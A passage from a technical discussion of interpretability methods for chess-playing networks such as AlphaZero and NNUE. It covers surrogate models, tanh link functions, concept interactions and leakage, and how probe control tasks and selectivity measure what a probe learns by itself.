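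If a network used Stockfish's formulas exactly, its evaluation would therefore be almost perfectly linear in these 13 labels but strongly nonlinear in raw counts of pieces and attackers. If boosted trees improve on a linear surrogate that uses the 13 labels, they have captured curves or interactions that are missing from Stockfish's formulas or differ from the ones in them.

### Interactions in engine evaluations

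NNUE's evaluations probably contain such interactions too. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson estimated piece values separately for different phases of the game, setting a pawn to 1 each time. As the game goes on, the other pieces lose value relative to the pawn in both the hand-written evaluation and NNUE. They attribute this to how often a single extra pawn decides an endgame.

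An interaction between material and game phase would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. A queen's estimated value partly reflects unlabelled concepts that tend to accompany it, such as attacks on the king, which are more common early in the game. If NNUE's evaluation included a constant value for a queen and a bonus for attacks, the queen's estimated value could still fall as attacks became rarer.

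NNUE's architecture makes the interaction easy to learn. It sends each position to one of eight sub-networks according to the number of pieces, so each sub-network can value a knight differently. Training doesn't require these values to differ, however, and NNUE also adds values for pieces on particular squares, which bypass the sub-networks and pass through only one linear layer. The routing alone is therefore weak evidence of a phase interaction in NNUE, but combined with the shifting piece values, it makes one likely.

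Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, looked for effects of context within single positions. SHAP applies Shapley values, which Pálsson and Björnsson used to divide up R², to an individual prediction. Spinnato used it to divide White's winning probability among the pieces. The program removes pieces other than the kings in many combinations, has Stockfish 17.1 evaluate each altered board, and averages how much the probability changes when a piece is added to different subsets of the others.

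In one position, a black rook restricted by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's chances, while a freer white rook contributes 0.56 to White's. In another, the black queen ranks as the worst piece on the board because a white bishop pins it. The clearest case is a white pawn on f4 that helps Black because it blocks a white checkmate on several of the altered boards. If the evaluation added up a value for each piece on its square, removing the f4 pawn would have the same effect whichever other pieces remained.

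The rook example is inconclusive because a simple table of piece values by square could also rate two rooks differently. An averaged contribution also can't show an interaction by itself. If two pieces add nothing alone but 0.4 together, each is assigned 0.2, the same as if each always added 0.2. Stockfish also searched for a tenth of a second on each altered board, so Spinnato's results include checkmates found by search and are not evidence about NNUE alone.

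### How a bounded output imitates interactions

Spinnato converted Stockfish's scores, in hundredths of a pawn, into probabilities between 0 and 1. This conversion makes concepts interact even if the scores are a plain sum of their contributions. Under his formula, an advantage of nine pawns raises White's winning probability from 50% to 96%, and a further nine pawns raise it only to 99.9%. The second advantage seems to be worth much less because White already has the first.

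The same pattern appears in real games. *Point Value by Regression Analysis* (Medvedev, 2015) compared material with results in almost 3,000 blitz games between chess engines and found that an S-shaped logistic curve fitted well. A two-pawn lead corresponded to an expected score of about 80%. On this curve, the first extra pawn adds about 17 percentage points and the third about 9.

AlphaZero's value head has a bounded output too, because it ends in tanh. Suppose it computed nothing more than tanh(x + y), where x and y are two advantages that are each either 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability:

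| x | y | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

The two concepts are simply added inside tanh, so the surrogate tanh(w₁x + w₂y + b) reaches an R² of 100% on these values without a product term. A plain linear surrogate gets 86%, and adding the product xy, which gets a negative weight, raises this to 100%. A researcher could easily misread that negative weight as evidence that the two concepts partly cancel each other.

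Statisticians call a function like tanh a link when it is applied to a weighted sum at the end. According to *Quickly Finding the Best Linear Model in High Dimensions* (2019), the nonlinearity that a linear fit misses in such a model comes from the link itself. This nonlinearity is real, since AlphaZero does apply tanh. It means that a player who is already winning gains little from another pawn, which is true of any measure of winning chances, but it doesn't show whether a bishop is worth more next to another bishop.

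The tanh link should therefore come first. McGrath and colleagues already use it, because it matches the range and the final step of AlphaZero's value head. To test for interactions, a researcher can record the R² of their surrogate and then add products inside the brackets, as in

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₁₂c₁c₂ + b).

Only the improvement over the first fit is evidence that the concepts interact. Undoing tanh on the network's values and fitting an ordinary linear model to the result is a poor shortcut because it stretches the extremes. Values of 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.65 and 3.80, so tiny differences between completely winning positions would dominate the fit.

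The right link function depends on the network. NNUE's raw score can fall outside tanh's range of −1 to 1, so tanh would be a poor choice unless the researcher first converts the score to winning chances. Leela's single number also depends on how likely a draw is, so two positions with equally large advantages can have different values if one is more likely to be drawn. No single curve applied to the advantage can reproduce that difference.

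No link can reproduce an interaction strong enough to reverse a concept's effect. Tanh always rises, so a concept that increases the sum can never lower the value. In the earlier example with a and b, bringing pieces near the king raised the value with a queen and lowered it without one. Such a reversal on held-out positions would be much better evidence of an interaction than an effect that only shrinks, although unlabelled concepts that vary with the labels could also cause a reversal.

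### What each kind of surrogate can express

Once the link is in place, a researcher can make the surrogate more flexible in several ways.

| Surrogate | What it adds | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Per-concept curves | A curved effect for each label, but no interactions | One graph per concept |
| Pairwise products | An effect that grows or shrinks in proportion to another label | One weight per pair |
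| Boosted trees | Thresholds, and combinations of several labels | Single trees, but hardly the sum of hundreds |
| Neural network | Almost any smooth combination of labels | Predictions, since single weights mean little |

Per-concept curves suit the squared king-danger penalty if the label is the danger before squaring. They would not help in the example with a and b, because a yes/no label takes only two values and a straight line already fits both, so the result stays at 38%. Products of labels raise it to 81%, but their shape is fixed. If an attack becomes dangerous only once a third piece joins it, a product of two labels can only approximate this.

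A surrogate should include curved terms for single concepts before it includes products of concepts, because chess labels are correlated. If material and mobility rise and fall together, their product is close to the square of material. A surrogate without curved terms may then put weight on the product, which would look like an interaction when the real effect is a curve in one concept.

Boosted trees handle thresholds well, and the number of tests in each tree limits how many labels can interact. With one test per tree, the model is a sum of step-shaped curves, one for each label, while a second test lets pairs of labels interact. Comparing the two versions shows whether an improvement comes from interactions or curves, because the learning method is otherwise the same. Trees have to build straight slopes from many small steps, so they can fit worse than a linear surrogate even if some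 concepts interact. Training them on the linear surrogate's residual avoids much of this problem.

A neural network handles slopes and smooth interactions more easily, but its weights are of little use to a reader. Its predictions can still reveal interactions. For two yes/no labels, the test is

f(yes, yes) − f(yes, no) − f(no, yes) + f(no, no),

where f is the surrogate's prediction before the link and the other labels stay fixed. The result is zero if the two effects simply add up. In the example with a and b, which has no link, it is 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. The same calculation works for boosted trees. It is less reliable for combinations of labels that rarely or never occur in chess, such as a strong king attack by a side with almost no pieces, because the surrogate has had little or no data there.

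## When does a flexible model start evaluating the position itself?

A value surrogate receives concept labels instead of the board, but the board determines every label, and enough labels together can reveal the board. A flexible surrogate may then learn to evaluate chess positions in general, using the labels only to work out where the pieces are. Its R² can be very high even if the network combines the concepts quite differently or doesn't use them at all.

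### Labels that identify the position

Suppose a researcher replaces human concepts such as mobility and king safety with 768 yes/no labels, one for each type and colour of piece on each square (is there a white knight on f3?). With a few more labels for the side to move, castling rights and the other information the network receives, no two positions have the same labels, so the irreducible residual is zero. A surrogate with enough capacity and data could then reach an R² of 1, but it would be a second chess evaluator using the same information as the network, not an explanation in terms of human concepts.

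Any labels that differ for every position bring the irreducible residual to zero, even arbitrary serial numbers that record nothing about the squares. But a surrogate could only use serial numbers if it had seen every position in training, because position 5,001 has no more in common with position 5,002 than with any other. McGrath and colleagues make a similar point about probes when they note that encrypting an image preserves all its information but makes it much harder to understand.

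The form of the labels matters in real data too. Poesia and Sampaio's random forest did far worse when given the piece on each square than when given readable features. The piece on each square almost completely identifies a position, but 200,000 training positions were too few for the forest to learn much about who was winning from it. A surrogate is therefore most likely to become a chess evaluator if its labels both narrow down the position and make it easy to evaluate, as good chess concepts do.

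### Two labels that only work together

In the earlier example, the network's value was v = 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.3ab + 0.2u. Only a and b had labels, so no surrogate could exceed an R² of 81%. We now add two labels, p and q, and assume that u = pq. Both p and q are +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of each other and of a and b.

Neither of the new labels, p and q, correlates with v. The only term of v that involves p is 0.2pq, and multiplying it by p gives 0.2q, which averages to zero. The same holds for q. A linear surrogate therefore gives both labels a weight of zero.

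| Surrogate | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear in a and b | 38% |
| Linear in a, b, p and q | 38% |
| Linear, plus ab | 81% |
| Linear, plus ab and pq | 100% |

Whether the last row explains anything depends on what p and q mean. Suppose White has one bishop and Black has one queen, p records whether the bishop is on a light square, and q records whether the queen is. The product pq is +1 if they are on squares of the same colour. Since a bishop can only attack pieces on squares of its own colour, the surrogate's 0.2pq term means that the network rates positions higher when White's bishop might be able to attack the queen, a chess idea that was missing from the list of labels.

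But p could also come from a scrambling rule that gives each position +1 or −1 more or less at random, with q set to +1 if p equals u and −1 if it doesn't. Neither label has any chess meaning, yet their product is still u, the surrogate still reaches 100%, and R² is the same as before. A chess player could tell the two cases apart by working out what the term pq stands for, which is feasible for one product but not for hundreds of trees.

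Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use a similar example to introduce their completeness score, which measures how much of a classifier's accuracy a set of concepts can recover:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

Their imaginary network outputs whether an odd number of independent yes/no concepts are true. The full set of concepts scores 1, but if any one is missing, the others are useless and the score is 0. A concept that seems worthless in a linear model may therefore be essential. They add that if completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may depend on something hard to explain.

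Yeh and colleagues calculate the score by training a small neural network to turn the concepts back into activations, then running those activations through the later layers of the original network. A chess version could pass the small network's output to AlphaZero's value head. This would tie the surrogate more closely to AlphaZero, but the small network could still do most of the evaluating.

### Six broad labels or a hundred fine ones

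Six yes/no labels can divide positions into at most 64 groups. Seventeen allow up to 131,072 groups, in principle enough to give each of 100,000 training positions its own combination of labels, and 116 allow about 8 × 10³⁴. Real labels overlap, so far fewer combinations occur, but a long list can still come close to identifying every position in a dataset.

The number of labels can be misleading if some are continuous. If each of the six Stockfish terms used by McGrath and colleagues could take 200 values, together they would allow 6.4 × 10¹³ combinations, about as many as 46 yes/no labels.

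Some of this detail comes from where the pieces stand. On an otherwise empty board, a knight attacks eight squares from f3, four from a4 and two from a1, so its contribution to mobility helps show where it is. Even Stockfish's material term can change when a knight moves to a better square without capturing anything.

A linear surrogate can make little use of these details because it has only one weight for the whole mobility score. Boosted trees can use them, since they can treat a score of 0.41 differently from one of 0.43. But they would need a lot of data to recover piece locations this way, so the problem is probably minor with six broad labels and 100,000 positions.

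Fine labels increase the risk that the surrogate evaluates the position itself, because they make evaluation easy. The 116 custom labels include whether a side can capture the opponent's queen and whether it threatens mate. With these and a material count, a surrogate has much of what a simple chess program needs. It could learn to ignore an extra queen that the opponent is about to capture, which is good chess whether or not the network does anything similar. Using only the six broad labels reduces this risk but leaves more of the value in the irreducible residual.

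### How small can a chess evaluator be?

A small surrogate may still be able to evaluate chess positions. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) reports that Stockfish gained about 80 Elo as soon as it adopted NNUE, which is a shallow network. NNUE runs at about half the speed of the hand-written evaluation, according to *Chess AI* (2021), so its evaluations had to be good enough to make up for searching fewer positions.

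*PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692, which is 945 points above the original Stockfish. This rating reflects the engine's search as well as NNUE, and *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) puts the engine's speed at millions of positions per second. Still, the rating means that a small network can evaluate positions well enough to support play far beyond any human's.

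After its first layer, the version of NNUE described earlier computes a score using layers of only 16 and 32 units. A neural surrogate with 100 hidden units is wider than either layer. NNUE's first layer is much larger because it has to turn piece placement into numbers that are easy to combine, but a surrogate starts with such numbers because Stockfish's concept formulas have already computed them.

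A flexible surrogate trained on 100,000 positions is unlikely to become as good as NNUE, which learned from millions. But it only has to evaluate chess a little better than the linear surrogate does to leave a smaller residual.

### Memorising positions and learning chess

Researchers test surrogates on held-out positions to detect memorisation. A surrogate that had only stored the value of each training position would have a perfect R² in training but predict the values of new positions poorly. This check works best if the training and test positions come from different games, since positions a move or two apart have similar labels and values.

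McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates and then sampled individual positions, so one game could supply both training and test positions. The risk was small because they drew 100,000 training positions from a pool of 100,000 games, about one per game. It would be greater if they had taken every position from a few thousand games.

Testing on held-out positions can't detect a surrogate that has learned general rules of chess, such as that an extra rook usually wins, because those rules also hold in new positions. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for concept probes. If a probe has learned something that merely accompanies a concept, testing on held-out data confirms that the association holds in new positions but can't show which of the two the network represents.

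A little algebra shows how well a general chess evaluator could do. Let w be a sound evaluation of a position and d = v − w the network's deviation from it. If a surrogate predicts w exactly, its residual is d, so

R² = 1 − E[d²] / Var(v).

Suppose the network's values have a variance of 0.25 and its typical (root-mean-square) deviation is 0.1. The surrogate's R² is then 1 − 0.01/0.25 = 0.96, even though it contains no information about this particular network. If the network were weaker and its typical deviation were 0.4, R² would be 0.36. A general chess evaluator is therefore easier to mistake for an explanation of a strong network than of a weak one.

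*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a result about the inside of networks. It studies a method for showing that a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, swap parts of the activations between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that a layer's activations identify the input, much as a long list of labels can identify a position.

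In one set of experiments, flexible maps made untrained language models match an algorithm perfectly on a grammatical task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough. The amount of flexibility needed for a good fit may therefore be informative even if the fit itself isn't.

### Boosted trees and a signal that was supposed to be gone

Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, ran into this problem with boosted trees. The networks predict molecular properties, and Steier wanted to know what their activations encode about a molecule's shape, apart from which atoms it contains. For 2,000 small molecules, Steier fitted a linear regression from composition (the fractions of five elements and the number of atoms) to the activations and kept only what the regression could not predict.

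As a check, Steier then tried to predict the average atomic mass from what was left. The average is a weighted sum of the element fractions, so it should no longer have been linearly predictable.

| Network | R² of ridge regression | R² of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, trained on small molecules | −0.003 | 0.71 |
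| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, found nothing, as expected. The trees recovered most of the variance, because removing the linear signal had left nonlinear information about composition. For example, suppose an activation equals z³, where z is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The best straight line through these points is 3.4z.

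| z | z³ | 3.4z | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | −8 | −6.8 | −1.2 |

The last column is uncorrelated with z, so a linear probe scores zero. But the column contains a different number for each value of z, so a tree can recover z perfectly.

Steier concludes that researchers should use linear probes on data of this kind. The trees' result was correct, since the activations still contained information about composition, but it would have been a mistake to treat their score as evidence about shape.

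A chess researcher could make the same mistake by removing material from AlphaZero's activations with a linear regression and then using trees to look for king safety. The trees might predict king safety from leftover traces of material, because the two are correlated.

Fitting trees to a linear surrogate's residual is different because it changes the target but not the labels. If the trees predict some of the residual, they may have found a curve or an interaction in the network's values. But that doesn't mean they have found a new kind of information, because they may only be using material in a nonlinear way.

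### Concept leakage

A concept bottleneck model is a network with two parts. The first predicts human concepts from the input, such as whether a bird has black wings. The second uses only those predictions to do the task, such as identifying the bird's species. Leakage occurs when the predictions carry information beyond the concepts.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, built to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its only concepts were "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", and the data contained neither digit. The right answer to both questions was always no, so the model should have done no better than chance (50%), but its accuracy was 69%. The first part produced probabilities that were slightly higher for some images than for others, and the second part learned to use these differences.

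Chess labels that come from a fixed rule can't leak in this sense. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer to the task, c the true labels, ĉ the predicted ones and H the remaining uncertainty. A value surrogate receives the true labels, so ĉ equals c and the leakage is zero.

Leakage would become possible if a researcher instead gave the surrogate the outputs of concept probes. For example, the largest errors of McGrath and colleagues' probe for Stockfish's total score suggest that the probe detects when a queen is about to be captured, which the label doesn't account for. A surrogate could use this information.

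Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues applies more directly to chess, because it includes labels from fixed rules. They divided the space of possible images at random many times and labelled each image according to which side it fell on. The labels had no meaning, but a model could still use them to tell odd digits from even ones:

| Random labels | Accuracy from yes/no labels | Accuracy from predicted probabilities |
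|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A model given the pixels directly reached 99%. Part of the R² of a surrogate with 116 chess labels may therefore come from the number of labels, regardless of what they mean.

Less of the research on what causes leakage applies here. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found more leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model when they removed some of the concepts the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the second part of the model was linear but the task was not. In both cases, training pushes the missing information into the predicted concepts. Fitting a surrogate doesn't change Stockfish's labels, so anything a linear surrogate can't express remains in the residual. But the labels already contain a lot of information about who is winning, because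 Stockfish's developers tuned the formulas to win games.

### Can a chess evaluator still explain the network?

A surrogate that has learned to evaluate chess may still have learned facts about the network, because it was trained to predict the network's values rather than the results of games. If it predicts held-out values better than any linear function of the labels could, the network's average value for given labels must be nonlinear in those labels, however the surrogate arrived at its predictions. A pattern can also hold for both chess and the network. For example, an exposed king matters more while the queens are on the board, and a strong network's values will probably reflect this.

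This defence covers what the network outputs, but not how it produces those outputs. The defence also doesn't make the surrogate understandable. With the scrambled labels, v does depend on pq, but a chess player learns nothing from this.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that an incomplete explanation can still be useful, and that extra information need not distort the role of the concepts. In one experiment with bird photographs, a model restricted to 22 concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while one that also had 500 unlabelled activations identified 73.3%. Training penalised the larger model for mistakes it made when given the correct concepts. For each species, its five largest weights shared an average of 4.31 concepts with those of the restricted model, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two training runs of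 the restricted model. Without the penalty, the overlap fell to 2.01.

A chess surrogate could likewise use fine details of the labels without changing how it uses material or king safety. But higher accuracy is useful in the bird model even if no one understands where it comes from, because the model has to identify birds. A chess surrogate isn't needed to evaluate positions, because the network already supplies the value of any position.

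## How do control tasks and selectivity measure what a probe learns by itself?

Language model researchers raised the problem that a probe may work out a concept by itself before chess researchers did. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also training the same kind of probe on a control task, whose made-up answers the network cannot have learned. If a probe does almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

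### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers based on the word and its context. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from these numbers, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Some words' tags depend on context ("run" can be a noun or a verb), but many words nearly always have the same tag. A probe can therefore get many answers right by identifying the word and giving the tag it usually had in the training data, even if ELMo encodes nothing about grammar.

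The control task measures how well a probe can memorise in this way. Hewitt and Liang drew one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word in both the training and test sentences. For example, "run" might always count as a preposition and "the" as a plural noun. They drew common tags more often than rare ones, so the mix of tags stayed about the same as in the real task.

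The tags are random, so the tag for "cat" doesn't help predict the tag for "dog", and the probe has to memorise each word's tag separately. Each word keeps the same tag in the test, so tags memorised in training are still correct. The highest achievable score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

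selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large neural one raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on real tags may come from the probe's extra capacity. The linear probe can also learn random tags by itself, since it got 71% of them right.

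The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The neural probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up two separate clues, that the word looks plural and that it is part of a name, and combined them itself. A neural probe on a chess network could likewise combine an attack on the king with the presence of queens to predict a king-safety score that the network never computes.

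### Which limits on capacity worked

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, are larger than necessary. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also raised selectivity at the right strength. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the roughly 40,000 sentences raised it too, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a long list of words.

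Dropout, which switches off a random part of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step, was the most popular method but did not reliably help. Stopping the training early made little difference to tagging either. Researchers usually use these two methods to narrow the gap between training and test scores, but a probe can memorise the control task without opening such a gap, because a memorised tag is correct in both the training and test data. The methods that worked did so only within a narrow range of settings, which Hewitt and Liang had to find by trial.

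On a harder task, low selectivity was weaker evidence against a neural probe. The probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, each distinct word always pointed to itself, always to the first word of the sentence or always to the last. The simplest probe scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, while a neural probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, for a selectivity of −0.7. After Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, a neural probe was still the most accurate, scoring 92.8 against 91.0 for the best simple probe. They take this as a sign that ELMo encodes some grammar in a form that the simple probe cannot read. A large capacity for memorising is therefore a reason to doubt a neural probe's advantage, but it doesn't prove that the advantage is spurious.

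### AlphaZero's two controls

McGrath and colleagues used two controls of their own. In the first, they trained the same sparse linear probe on AlphaZero's input, 7,616 numbers that describe the position and its recent history. If this probe can predict a concept, a good score at block 10 is no evidence that AlphaZero has computed that concept. For example, a linear probe can predict each side's piece count from the input by adding up the pieces. The comparison isn't quite even, because a probe on a block gets more than twice as many numbers.

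The second control replaces the concept with a random number for each position, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. McGrath and colleagues wanted to rule out that their probes scored well only because a model with so many inputs can separate arbitrary points. This can happen with little data, since a linear probe with 16,384 weights and a constant can usually match any numbers on 16,385 positions. But they trained on up to 100,000 positions, removed duplicates and measured R² on held-out positions, which leaves very little of this effect for the control to measure.

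No held-out position occurred in training, and its random number is unrelated to its activations and to every other position's number. Write r for this number and r̂ for the probe's prediction. Since the two are independent and r averages zero, the expected squared error is 1 + E[r̂²], so on a large test set

R² = 1 − (1 + E[r̂²]) / 1 = −E[r̂²].

The best possible score is 0, for a probe that always predicts the average. Three imaginary probes show how little the held-out score reveals about memorising:

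| Behaviour on the random target | R² in training | R² on held-out positions |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorises every training position, predicts 0 for new ones | 1 | 0 |
| Memorises every training position, predicts unrelated numbers of the same spread for new ones | 1 | −1 |

The first probe has no capacity and the second has an enormous amount, but they get the same held-out score. Subtracting that score to get a selectivity would be misleading. Suppose two probes both reach an R² of 0.70 on king safety, but score 0 and −0.20 on the random target. Their selectivities would be 0.70 and 0.90, so the probe that overfits more would look better.

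The control can still detect overfitting. Without a penalty on its weights, a linear probe with 16,384 inputs and 100,000 training positions would fit about 16% of the noise in training. It would score about −0.2 on held-out positions if the activations were roughly normally distributed. The sparsity penalty should keep that score much closer to zero. A held-out score clearly above zero would point to a mistake, such as copies of the same position in both the training and test sets. These checks can't rank probes by how much of a concept they learned by themselves.

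Hewitt and Liang distinguish control tasks from earlier experiments that gave each training example its own random label to test whether a network could fit pure noise. A control task instead gives each word a random label, which stays the same whenever the word recurs. A chess control task would likewise need to attach its labels to something that recurs in many positions, such as a pawn structure.

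### Both kinds of control in 2026

The requirement that something recur is easy to overlook. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that every probing study report a control task. They define a control task as assigning random labels to inputs and don't mention that the labels should belong to recurring types, so AlphaZero's random target would satisfy their definition.

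Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, used a control much like AlphaZero's. One task was to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. For the control, Jiang swapped whole sequences of answers between strings. Control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes on the real answers exceeded 99.9%. Selectivity was therefore about 50 points, which is just the real score minus the score for guessing. The control confirms that the probes don't succeed on unrelated answers, but a probe with far more capacity would probably have had the same control score.

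Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, stayed closer to the original idea. They had language models solve problems step by step and saved the activations at each word or word fragment. They then copied these activations, one position at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They used a linear probe to predict this result from the copied activations alone.

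Activations from early in the reasoning were known to succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this shortcut. The first assigns one random answer to each position in the reasoning and keeps it the same across questions, just as Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random tag. The second shuffles the real answers among activations from the same position, which preserves only the success rate at each position.

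They scored the probes by how often a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. These are the averages over 25 tasks:

| Model | Real task | Random answer per position | Answers shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The first control score is well above 0.5, so the probes can recover some information about position. The real scores are about 0.2 higher, a difference that position alone doesn't explain. On one task about cause and effect, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, slightly below its score on the first control. Assigning a random target to each activation would have given scores of about 0.5 throughout and would not have revealed the shortcut.

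### Does selectivity describe the probe or the network?

The usual argument for control tasks is that the network cannot have learned random answers, so the control score must come from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the random-tag task on two copies of the language model GPT-2, one trained normally and one with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both.

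| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 |
| Neural probe | 69.6 | 45.7 | 24.4 |
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 |

It fell for every method. Prompting, which Li and colleagues proposed as an alternative to probes, adds a trained prefix to the sentence and lets GPT-2 produce the tag. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But prompting learns the least by itself when judged by accuracy on the real tags with the random GPT-2. It scored 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% for always giving the most common tag, while the neural probe scored 47.9%.

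The dependence on the network makes sense, because a probe can only memorise a word's tag if it can recognise the word from the activations. A linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, while its control accuracy was 71.2 and 65.2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, and that the probe's small advantage there comes from recognising the word, not from the layer representing parts of speech better, as earlier researchers had thought. Selectivity therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe.

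This weakens an argument in the AlphaZero study. McGrath and colleagues correctly argue that because they trained every probe in the same way, any difference in score between two blocks or checkpoints must come from AlphaZero's activations. But the activations can change in more than one way. AlphaZero may have started to compute king safety, or it may have rearranged its information about the pieces so that the same probe can compute king safety more easily. A control task with recurring types, run on every block, could show whether memorising gets easier from one block to the next. The study's random target can't show this, because its score is close to zero in every block.

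### Random answers or random activations

A researcher can also keep the real answers and randomise the activations, as Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2020. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two methods come to the same thing. They start from the probe's average loss, which is high if the probe gives the correct answers low probabilities. It splits into three parts:

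loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the answers T before seeing the activations R, and I(T; R) is how much the activations reduce it. KL(p ‖ q) is how far the probe's probabilities q are from the correct ones p. H(T) is the same for every probe, so a low loss can mean that the activations are informative or that the probe has learned the task well, which are Hewitt and Liang's two explanations.

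A control task replaces the answers with random ones unrelated to the activations. This makes I(T; R) zero, so the control loss minus the real loss equals I(T; R) for the real answers, plus a constant and the difference between the two KL terms. Randomising the activations instead also makes the information zero and gives nearly the same expression. If the probes fit equally well in both cases, the two methods differ only by terms that don't depend on the network.

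In practice the two methods agreed only weakly. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes under more than 10,000 settings on English, French and Spanish, and ranked the settings by each method. The rank correlations between the methods were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so a researcher could easily have picked a different best probe depending on the method. Zhu and Rudzicz still consider this good agreement, because switching between accuracy and loss within a single method gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18.

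The proof also requires the random answers to be independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's tags are not, because each word keeps the same randomly drawn tag and ELMo's activations identify most words. This is how a probe can get 92.8% of the tags right. AlphaZero's random target satisfies the condition, so the proof fits noise targets better than the control task it was meant to describe.

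A network with random weights is a different control because its activations still carry information about the input. This is useful for chess because an untrained AlphaZero passes on much of the information about where the pieces are, which gives a probe the chance to compute a concept from the piece positions alone. McGrath and colleagues in effect ran this control by probing early checkpoints. Their probe for Stockfish's total score did very badly until about 16,000 training steps, so a sparse linear probe evidently can't compute that score from just any encoding of the board. A neural probe might do better on the same checkpoints.

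### Memorising answers and learning a rule

The answers in a control task are random, so the task measures only how well a probe can memorise. Many chess concepts follow rules, and a probe that has learned a concept's rule doesn't need to memorise anything.

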